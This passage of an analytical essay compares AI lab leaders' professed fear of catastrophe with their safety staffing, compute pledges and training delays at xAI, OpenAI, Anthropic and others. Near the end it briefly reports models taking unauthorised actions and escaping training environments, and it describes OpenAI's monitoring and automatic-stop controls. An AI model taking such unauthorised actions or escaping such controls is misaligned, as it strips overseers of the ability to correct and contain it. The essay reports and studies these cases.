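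Formally, Mark Zuckerberg has about as much freedom as the head of a listed company can have. Some Meta shares carry ten votes each, and he owns most of those, so he has a majority of the votes with much less than half of the shares. Other shareholders can complain or sell but can't remove him. He set up Meta's new AI division despite his finance chief's warning about what failure would cost. If Meta has few technical safety researchers, he would find it hard to blame the other shareholders.

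Yann LeCun was Meta's best-known sceptic about AI catastrophe, but he did not control the company's budget. He stopped running its AI research group in 2018 and stayed on as chief AI scientist. His scepticism is therefore a poor explanation for Meta's small safety team, though it may have mattered in other ways, for example by making Meta less attractive to researchers who feared a catastrophe. That would have affected who wanted to work there rather than how Meta allocated its money.

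Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, so he is about as free as Zuckerberg to spend as he chooses. His stated fear of extinction is much greater than Zuckerberg's, yet outsiders can see hardly any safety team at xAI. Since other shareholders can't be stopping him, either he doesn't think a safety team is the way to reduce the danger, he has other priorities, his managers and recruits have failed to build one, or he is less worried than he sounds.

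Anthropic is unusual in dividing control between a trust and its founders. Under the structure in its registration statement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's shares, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, hold just over half of the votes on almost everything else through a company of their own. Ordinary investors therefore have little say over how much Amodei spends on safety, and the trustees are unlikely to object if he spends more. Investors can still refuse to buy shares, which matters because Anthropic spends so much on computing. Competition from rivals also constrains Amodei, as he has acknowledged by asking everyone to slow down together.

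Anthropic is also a poor case for studying the effect of one person's beliefs, because the founders designed this structure. If a chief executive less worried about catastrophic risk replaced Amodei, the trust, the other founders and several thousand employees would remain, and the safety team might hardly change.

Sam Altman has less formal protection. He has no controlling block of shares, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business. The board dismissed him in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. His position seems to depend more on employees and investors than on the board. Many employees would become much richer if the company kept growing, so he may find it easier to hire safety researchers than to delay a product for them.

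Demis Hassabis probably has the least say over his lab's total budget. He reports to Sundar Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. Hassabis presumably has more freedom to divide up the staff and computing power he gets. If so, his beliefs should affect safety's share of DeepMind's research, while Pichai's should affect how much money DeepMind gets and what Google lobbies for.

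Evidence from Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind counts against the simple version of direct allocation, although three companies can't settle much. If discretion worked as expected, belief and staffing would match best at Meta and xAI and worst at DeepMind. Meta fits, but xAI has the worst match of all, and DeepMind has the second-largest team in the September 2025 estimate even though its worried leader can't set his own budget.

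### How much of this applies to AI

The effect sizes in these studies can't be applied to AI leaders. For example, the 0.4 from the survey of finance chiefs doesn't mean that a leader whose p(doom) rises by ten points will plan four per cent more safety spending. Finance chiefs can compare their earnings forecasts with actual earnings every quarter, but AI leaders will never get a test of their beliefs about extinction that anyone could learn from. Finance chiefs kept making predictable errors despite this regular feedback, so AI leaders could overestimate or underestimate the risk for much longer.

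The evidence on founders applies better to AI leaders. In the study of sudden deaths, share prices fell by about 6% when the chief executive was a founder in the youngest third of the sample, below the age of 59, and rose by about 7% when he was a founder in the oldest third. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control, which magnifies the effect of both good and bad ones. All five AI leaders are under 59 and founded or co-founded the organisation they run (in Musk's case, both SpaceX and xAI). Findings about hired managers at mature companies probably understate how much these leaders matter. Following managers from one job to the next can't measure their influence, because the effect of a founder who has never run another AI company can't be separated from the effect of the company he built.

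Complexity is another reason to expect a larger effect. In Dessein and Santos's theory, from *Managerial Style and Attention*, managers have limited attention and focus it on what they already understand. Small differences in managers' expertise can therefore lead to very different companies when the business is complicated, but matter little when it is simple. Amodei and Hassabis both worked as scientific researchers before they ran AI companies, and Altman and Zuckerberg did not. On this theory, the two scientists might give more attention to safety research even if all four men were equally afraid.

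AI companies also grow much faster than the companies in most of these studies. A leader with a fixed budget has to take money from other teams to give safety more, and those teams will resist. When a company's computing power is growing fourfold a year, its leader can give safety a large part of the increase without taking anything from other teams. But if the safety teams only keep the computing power they had last year, their share falls by three-quarters without anyone deciding to cut it.

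Safety researchers' salaries are so small compared with the cost of computing power that most owners would probably not object to them. A leader therefore probably has more discretion over headcount than over computing power. A worried leader who has a large safety team with few chips may have acted on his belief only where nobody would oppose the spending.

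## Professed concern and safety investment at xAI and OpenAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both warned of an AI catastrophe, but critics say neither has funded enough work to prevent one. They say hardly anybody at xAI works on safety. OpenAI employs far more safety staff, but it reportedly never gave one of its safety teams the fifth of its computing power that it had publicly promised.

### xAI's safety team

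In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, its best model at the time, without the safety reports that its rivals usually publish. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's remark that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI hadn't published the results. In August xAI published a description of its tests, together with a safety framework it had promised for May. Because Hendrycks is an outside adviser, a count of full-time staff omits him and slightly understates xAI's safety expertise.

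In February 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in The Washington Post (*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*) that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. The number came from two of the Post's sources, and neither Musk nor xAI responded to its detailed request for comment. Mentat's summary gives the same figure for xAI, but it may have come from the Post, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

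Besides these two or three people, there were safety teams at X, the social network that had merged with xAI in March 2025. According to the Post, these teams repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to take their concerns to. Counting them would raise xAI's product safety headcount, perhaps by a lot, but add nothing to its technical safety research.

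In early December 2025, three of the senior xAI employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and Grok's behavior announced they were leaving. That month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and users began using them to "undress" real people in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations.

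xAI then started recruiting for its safety team. The Post describes one advert for an engineer to build systems that detect abuse, spam and threats to children's safety, and another for a manager to deal with law enforcement. This is product safety work, and the three investigations are enough to explain it.

More people left before the recruiting could have had much effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February. Half of the 12 founders had now left. Ba thanked Musk and said he would stay close to the team, so his exit alone is not evidence of a dispute over safety. Musk said some of the recent departures were part of a restructuring to speed up the company's work.

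Former employees gave The Verge a harsher account. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that another said there was no safety at all in the company and that Musk was deliberately making Grok less restrained because he saw safety measures as censorship. Both were anonymous, and only one made the claim about censorship, which concerns what Musk thinks. Their claim that xAI lacked a safety team is easier to believe because Musk didn't dispute it. He replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that a safety department would be a powerless fake meant to calm outsiders.

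In June 2026 Devin Kim, an engineer who had left xAI the previous September, sued the company and SpaceX in a California court. He says xAI fired him after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety, and before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on the subject, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that he warned, among other things, that Grok might spread discrimination or information about weapons. The suit centres on Ba, whom Kim accuses of ignoring Musk's direction. Neither company responded immediately, and no court has ruled on the claims.

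If Kim is right about Ba, Musk may have wanted more safety work than his managers delivered. But Musk had months to correct this after Ba left, and the Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to early June, still couldn't find a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also found that xAI's safety framework has some useful danger thresholds but doesn't specify who decides what happens when a model crosses one.

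### How Musk could believe his own warnings

Musk has a theory of AI safety in which a safety team matters little. He explained it in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes through point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk argues that people won't be able to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so all they can do is give it good values beforehand. The value he cares most about is a desire to understand the universe, because he thinks this requires caring about truth, since deluded minds don't discover new physics. He expects a curious AI to keep humans around because it would find them interesting and want to see where humanity goes.

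On this theory, the engineers who train Grok are the safety staff, although no outsider would count them. The Post mentions hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's answers to improve them. If truthfulness is the safeguard, some of these tutors were also doing safety work in 2025, when the official safety team had at most three people. Research on controlling AI would be largely wasted, since Musk thinks control is impossible. Filters that stop a model from saying what it believes is true could even do harm by teaching it to deceive. Musk could therefore be terrified of AI and still see no point in hiring safety researchers.

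Mowshowitz points out an obvious weakness in the theory. People may be more interesting than rocks, but an AI with the whole universe to work with could presumably make things more interesting than people. And if it only wanted to know where humanity was going, the easiest way to settle the question would be to ensure that humanity had no future.

Someone who sincerely believed the theory would also want to check that Grok had the right values. Musk seems to agree, since in the same interview he recommended interpretability, praised Anthropic's work on it and called for good tools to trace why a model went wrong. This work needs specialists. The Future of Life Institute counted no safety papers from xAI, so if the company has such specialists, they don't seem to publish.

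Some of xAI's products also fit the theory badly. The Post obtained the instructions for Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, which told it to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. At the time, Musk was promoting a new measure of how many seconds people spent talking to Grok. A chatbot that fakes jealousy to keep a lonely person talking isn't seeking the truth, though one could argue that Ani is a character and that an honest model can play a part, as an honest actor can. Even so, it is hard to see how this work would have made Grok safer, and xAI had staff to spare for it.

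Musk may also mean something unusual by a bad outcome. He told Patel he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that the important thing was for consciousness to continue. He also called himself "very pro-human" and wants people to be "along for the ride". His p(doom) doesn't show whether he would regard a universe full of conscious machines as a partial success or a total loss. Someone who would regard it as a partial success has less reason to fund work on keeping humans in control of AI.

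The argument that safety is everyone's job is separate and weaker. Musk said that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and the safest rocket. Mowshowitz replies that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. Even if Musk were right about both companies, rocket engineers learn from test flights that explode, and nobody could learn from an AI catastrophe in the same way. X's staff also had difficulty finding anyone at xAI to warn, which suggests that in practice no one there was responsible for safety.

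In April 2023, three months before he announced xAI, Musk said on television that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out an interesting part of it. He can't have invented that argument to excuse a staffing decision in 2025. His remark that safety is everyone's job looks much more like a rationalisation, because he made it in February 2026, after the safety staff had left and former employees had complained about it.

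### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would try to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over the four years.

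This promise was smaller than "20% of OpenAI's computing power" suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company had 100 units of computing power in 2023, so the team was due 20, and that the total then tripled every year.

| Year | OpenAI's total | Promised to the team | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2024 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

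OpenAI could have fully kept its pledge and still given the team less than one per cent of its computing power by the end of the four years. The pledge could also be read less generously, as 20 units spread over the whole period, or five a year.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to getting the 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

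Leike had led the team, so he knew how much computing power it received, and Altman's reply didn't contradict him. But nearly every research manager in AI wants more chips than they get, and OpenAI published no figures showing how far it fell short of its promise. Demand for ChatGPT was also using up chips in 2023 faster than the company could have expected a year earlier. That would explain why OpenAI broke the promise, but a promise of computing power does little to help a team if it holds only when nobody else wants the chips.

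Sutskever left the same week as Leike. He was the team's strongest advocate, but he had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November and probably had little influence by the time he left. That may be partly why the team was losing arguments over chips. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and spread its remaining members across other research teams.

### The teams that closed

Superalignment was the first of several safety-related teams that OpenAI closed or reportedly closed.

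| Team | Its work | End | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more intelligent than people | May 2024 | Both leaders left; remaining members joined other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI | October 2024 | Its head left; others moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to its staff and the public | February 2026 | Its head became "chief futurist"; about six others moved to other teams |
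| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | July 2026, disputed | Senior staff in existing teams took over its subjects |

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team, and the answer depends on what counts as a team. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI denied this, saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams now handle these subjects, and Constantin adds that nobody seems to have lost a job.

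A reorganisation like this can leave the amount of safety work unchanged or hide a large cut. Suppose a company dissolves a team of 20 full-time safety researchers. Eight resign, and the other 12 move to other teams, where they spend half their time on safety. Newspapers can correctly report that the company scrapped a team of 20, and the company can correctly reply that it laid nobody off, but the work has fallen from 20 full-time people to the equivalent of six.

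Ending Superalignment probably did reduce OpenAI's safety research, at least for a while. The team's leaders left, and by that summer nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had gone, according to the former researcher's estimate in Goldman's report. The evidence for a cut at the other three is much weaker. AGI Readiness gave advice and Mission Alignment mostly communicated, so closing them took little or nothing from technical safety research, whatever else the company lost. The four cases are too different to count together as proof that OpenAI keeps abandoning safety research.

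Disbanding a safety team can weaken safety work even if all its members continue that work elsewhere. A team has a head who can ask for chips and object to a launch, and its members have a manager who won't reassign them to a late product. A team can also consider how dangers combine. If a model is quite good at both hacking and improving itself, neither the cyber specialist nor the self-improvement specialist might worry, although the combination should worry both. Constantin similarly says that no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

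However, a separate safety team can be easy to ignore. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind found that its main difficulty was getting known safety methods into Gemini, which may be easier for people who sit with the engineers building the model. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that the departing executive's replacement would run both research and safety. That could bring safety into OpenAI's decisions about what to train next, or it could put one person in charge of both speeding up development and slowing it down. Combining the roles would also make safety staff harder to count.

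### OpenAI's safety work in 2026

OpenAI still has many people working on safety. It gave the Future of Life Institute the names of the heads of its Safety Systems and Alignment groups, and the broadest outside count puts its safety staff at about 200. In February 2026 it hired a new head of Preparedness from Anthropic. The hire is some evidence of OpenAI's intentions that winter, but weaker evidence of what it had built by August, when its description of who led work on each risk mentioned Jain and the specialist leaders.

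After the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on any research task where they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked the tasks one by one before restarting them. On 7 August it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to one kind of training on the company's latest models. The largest planned run was still on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

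OpenAI says many research tasks had to wait until it could move them to more secure systems, and that it put safety and alignment tasks at the front of the queue. In 2024, Leike's team had complained of being at the back. This bears directly on OpenAI's old promise, though the account is the company's own and a place in this queue isn't the same as a share of all its chips. Still, one would expect the opposite if OpenAI's leaders had simply stopped caring about safety research after Superalignment.

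OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run them. The match with the 20% pledged in 2023 is a coincidence, because the two percentages are of different totals. If the monitored models used 30 of every 100 units of the company's computing power, monitoring them would take another six. Monitoring also guards against misbehavior by today's models, while the pledge was for research on controlling much stronger ones. Monitoring therefore doesn't fulfill the pledge, but it does show OpenAI using computing power for safety that its product teams also want.

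The monitoring depends on people as well as chips. Automatic detectors watch the activity inside the model and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, or they must pause the work. The whole process could take an hour, a long time for a model that is good at hacking. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run in which a model could use tools. eWeek took the announcement as an admission that the company's safety rules were out of date (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

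OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a fuller system in November, with separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models now train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has got online anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output must end within 35 seconds. Automatic stops remove the hour of waiting in the cases they cover. They also reduce the number of people who have to be on call, so a company's safety headcount could fall as its safety improves.

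Other plans would need more staff. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that a company should have structured safety documents before it continues any advanced training run of the kind OpenAI paused. These documents would be based on the "safety case", a detailed argument with evidence that engineers in aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe enough. Some people would have to write the documents, and others should look for flaws in them. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, which is also what its 2023 announcement was.

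### Two different gaps

xAI has few people working on the dangers Musk fears, while OpenAI failed to give its safety team the fifth of its computing power it had promised. Headcount alone would make OpenAI look responsible and xAI reckless, but it leaves out that broken promise. xAI avoided breaking a similar promise only by never making one, which shouldn't count in its favor. Despite its shortfall, OpenAI still does far more safety research than outsiders can find at xAI.

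Both companies have nominally moved toward spreading responsibility for safety across their staff. Musk says safety is everyone's job, and OpenAI has divided Preparedness among several teams. But OpenAI can say who is responsible for biological risk and whom that person reports to, while xAI has apparently named nobody. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Altman can overrule his safety staff, but this process lets them make him do so formally. The Future of Life Institute found no advisory or oversight body in xAI's framework.

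Direct allocation alone explains xAI poorly, because Musk was one of the industry's most frightened leaders but ended up with the smallest safety team. His theory of truth-seeking AI could explain this, since he may have put people where he thought they would help. But if a worried leader can have either a big safety team or a tiny one, depending on his theory of safety, knowing that he is worried no longer helps predict how many safety staff he will hire. Direct allocation explains OpenAI better. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and the company set up Superalignment weeks later. The plan failed where it competed with products for chips, which is where one would expect a sincere leader with limited freedom to compromise.

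A company that only wanted to look responsible might have acted similarly. Outsiders could see the announcement of Superalignment and its famous leaders, but not whether the team received the chips it was promised, which it reportedly didn't. The announcement also came two months after Altman had asked senators to license AI developers, when Congress was paying close attention. But promising a specific share of computing power, such as 20%, just for show is risky, because researchers who don't receive it can resign and say so publicly, as Leike did.

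Musk accuses other companies of this kind of signalling when he calls safety departments fake. xAI began its own recruiting drive only after regulators had opened investigations, so the drive may also have been a signal, or just a response to legal trouble. If xAI wanted to impress outsiders, it missed an opportunity by not returning the Future of Life Institute's survey, where reporting a sizeable safety team would have helped its grade.

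Departures changed the staff at both companies, though leaders may not have decided how large it should be. One of xAI's former employees told The Verge that people survived there by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants", and a company like that will gradually lose those who would argue for a safety team. The way a company allocates computing power may have led to this kind of selection, since Leike left OpenAI partly because his team couldn't get chips. A study that treated the departures and the budget as separate causes would miss this link.

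In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's staff may have influenced Altman more than he influenced them. He sounded much more worried in September than in July. Between those months, OpenAI halted some of its training because of its own tests and the Hugging Face incident. This order of events, with safety work coming before the change in tone, is consistent with reverse causation. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for "extreme caution", as OpenAI notes in a statement on policy. But the incident was in the news, so it could have alarmed Altman without any influence from his safety staff. xAI had very few people who might have raised such concerns with Musk, and if Kim's account is true, the company fired one of them who was about to do so.

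Rationalisation is easiest to suspect when a belief appears after the decision it justifies. Musk's contempt for safety departments fits this pattern, because he expressed it after his own was gone. Altman's more optimistic statements in 2025 also came after OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment, the team meant to make superintelligence manageable, though he may have been adjusting to the political mood in Washington rather than excusing the dissolution.

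## Safety staffing as evidence of sincerity

Musk says that safety departments are fakes meant to calm outsiders. He could be right about some of them, because a leader who only wants to look responsible might hire the same people as one who is afraid. To tell the two apart, outsiders have to compare what the team costs each kind of leader, and economists have a standard model for doing so.

### Spence's model

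The economist Michael Spence published the model in 1973, using education as his main example. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If studying is harder for less able people, there may be an amount of education that only able people find worth completing for a higher wage. Employers can then use the degree to tell the two groups apart, even if students learn nothing useful. But if studying were equally hard for everyone, both groups would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

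For an AI company, the hidden quality is the leader's sincerity, and the safety team plays the role of the degree. The reward is a reputation for caring about safety, which can attract researchers and customers and make regulators friendlier. A sincere leader gives up less on balance by funding the team because he also values its research.

Suppose each safety researcher costs $2 million a year, including some computing power, and a reputation for sincerity is worth $150 million a year. An insincere leader wants only the reputation, so he will imitate a sincere one as long as the team costs less than $150 million, which means fewer than 75 people. A sincere leader also values each researcher's work at $1 million a year, so his net cost is $1 million per person, and he will hire up to 150 people if that is what it takes to convince outsiders. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart only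 by a team of 75 to 150 people. In general, if a researcher costs c, a sincere leader values the work at v, and the reputation is worth R, the range runs from R/c to R/(c − v).

If the reputation becomes worth $2 billion a year, the range is 1,000 to 2,000 people. The table gives each leader's yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars, from building a team that earns him the reputation.

| Team size | Insincere, reputation worth $150m | Sincere, reputation worth $150m | Insincere, reputation worth $2bn | Sincere, reputation worth $2bn |
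|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +50 | +100 | +1,900 | +1,950 |
| 100 | −50 | +50 | +1,800 | +1,900 |
| 200 | −250 | −50 | +1,600 | +1,800 |
| 1,200 | −2,250 | −1,050 | −400 | +800 |

If a safety team of 100 costs $200 million and a reputation for sincerity is worth $150 million, hiring the team proves that a leader is sincere, because an insincere leader would lose $50 million by doing the same. If the reputation is worth $2 billion, an insincere leader would gain $1.8 billion, so hiring the team no longer shows that a leader is sincere.

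The larger figure may be closer to the truth. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. If its reputation for safety raised the price by 2.5%, that reputation was worth about $2 billion in that sale alone. A company would then need at least 1,000 safety researchers to prove its sincerity, but the whole field had only about 620 technical safety staff, according to the September 2025 estimate.

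A good reputation also helps with hiring. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that some applicants cite the practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the other companies to overestimate its value.

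Even a team large enough to prove that a leader is sincere may not show how worried he is. Suppose a researcher costs $2 million and a reputation for sincerity is worth $150 million. A sincere leader who values each researcher's work at $500,000 and one who values it at $1.5 million can both stop at 75 people, the smallest team that an insincere leader wouldn't copy. Their teams would grow if the reputation became more valuable, but not if they became more frightened. Team size directly measures concern only for a leader who values a researcher's work at more than it costs, because he would hire even with no audience.

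### How headcount does on this test

Hiring product safety staff is no evidence of a leader's sincerity about catastrophic risk if those staff pay for themselves. Even an insincere leader will hire an engineer who saves the company $3 million a year by blocking scams. A large safety headcount that includes many such people is therefore weak evidence of sincerity.

Some alignment research also improves products. If each researcher adds $1.5 million a year to revenue, the net cost of each one falls from $2 million to $500,000. An insincere leader would then hire up to 300 people for a reputation worth $150 million, so the team of 100 would again not be evidence of sincerity. Research on whether a future model might hide its aims is a better signal than research on getting models to follow instructions, because it does less to improve products.

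Outsiders also can't check the numbers. A leader with 30 safety researchers could claim to have 100, or give safety titles to 70 engineers who do other work, and save the $140 million a year that 70 more researchers would cost. A former employee might expose the deception, which is roughly how reports emerged that OpenAI had not kept its computing pledge. But a shortfall in staff is harder to prove when there is no agreed definition of a safety researcher.

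Safety researchers' salaries are small compared with computing costs, but in Spence's model hiring them can still distinguish sincere leaders from insincere ones, as long as a reputation for safety is worth less than the salaries. That reputation becomes more valuable as a company gains customers and sells shares, while salaries rise much more slowly. A safety team that a start-up would fund only out of conviction may therefore be worth funding for publicity alone five years later.

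Real signals rarely separate sincere leaders from insincere ones perfectly. Suppose an outsider thinks a leader is 70% likely to be sincere, and that 90% of sincere leaders and 80% of insincere ones would build a sizable safety team. Seeing such a team should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 72%. Seeing no team should lower it to about 54%, because insincere leaders are twice as likely to go without one. These percentages are invented, but whenever nearly every leader has a reason to build a safety team, lacking one is more informative than having one.

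That counts against Musk, though less than it would against most leaders, because his theory of AI safety gives him little reason to hire such a team even if he is sincere.

### Anthropic delays a training run

Delaying a model can cost far more than salaries. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. He wanted time to improve the company's alignment methods and the security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale.

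Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the next model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year, launching it six weeks late would cost about $2.3 billion, enough to pay the hypothetical team of 100 for more than 11 years.

The real delay may be much shorter, because Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the launch also slipped by two or three days, the same calculation would give a cost of $110 million to $165 million, or the yearly cost of 55 to 80 safety researchers. But the forecast is about when AI becomes dangerous,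 and Anthropic's next product could be delayed by much more.

A delay can be good evidence of sincerity even if it makes no one safer, just as a degree can be good evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing. But the delay has to be a smaller net sacrifice for a sincere leader than for an insincere one, and it is smaller because of the safety he gets in return. If the delay adds little time before dangerous AI arrives, that safety has to come from better security and alignment, and outsiders can't yet judge how much of either Anthropic will achieve by January.

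Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up by pausing pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training. If so, the pause would be a normal gap between runs. Another reader replied that someone inside would probably expose such a trick. Outside evaluators might also be able to check, since Anthropic has given some of them, including the testing organisation METR, access similar to that of employees.

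Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Even an insincere leader would take an action that raises his company's share price. But one morning's trading is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, especially since rumours had spread that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading, so the announcement can't have helped to sell them, but he also didn't have to risk buyers paying less for them because of it.

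The delay looks more voluntary than most, since Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. By contrast, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes an earlier slowdown in which the company stopped training in some environments while it added monitoring and made them harder to escape. Even an insincere leader would have had to fix the problems that prompted that slowdown. By November, however, Anthropic was under pressure from critics. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it unsafe, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

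Until January, the delay is partly a promise, because Anthropic could still start the run early. Once it has lost the six weeks, it can't get them back.

Amodei announced a staffing change at the same time, and it may be better evidence of sincerity than the delay. In the preceding months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The 2025 estimate put Anthropic's technical safety staff at only 40, though many of the people who moved will do security or monitoring work that the estimate didn't cover.

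Moving existing staff to safety work costs a company more than hiring new people if the staff were already doing valuable work. If each of 100 model builders would have added $10 million a year to revenue, moving them costs $1 billion a year, five times as much as hiring 100 safety researchers at $2 million each. The cost is lower for pretraining staff, who have less to do while pretraining is on hold, and better security offsets some of the cost by protecting a valuable product from theft. The moves have no end date, so counting the same teams in late 2027 would show whether the moves lasted.

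### Anthropic holds back releases

Amodei also disclosed in his essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because the filters meant to detect misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he called such delays costly and added that Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing.

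Holding back a trained model probably costs a company more per week than delaying pretraining, because it has already paid for the training and can offer the model only to selected customers. The cost is lower if the company's older models are still the best that customers can buy. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals that autumn, so it could afford to wait longer than a company that was losing customers.

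No law requires the hold, but Anthropic also has commercial reasons for it. A criminal who misuses a poorly protected model can do the company a lot of legal and political damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also have to get through a federal review that is officially voluntary. Better filters presumably help with that. Mowshowitz's overall view is that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

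Anthropic could end the hold whenever it decided that its filters were good enough, and it has already reversed another. According to a timeline by The Next Web, in the first half of 2026 the company withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for an industry slowdown and then released the model anyway. Ending a hold isn't necessarily a broken promise, since the point is to wait until a model is safe to release. In October Amodei offered an earlier hold as evidence of good faith. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic had kept back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away companies under Chinese control. Four months without sales is a large cost, and Anthropic has already paid it, unlike the cost of a promised delay. The lost customers are a cost too, though a company that wants to stay on good terms with Washington might have turned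 them away anyway.

### OpenAI shelves a model

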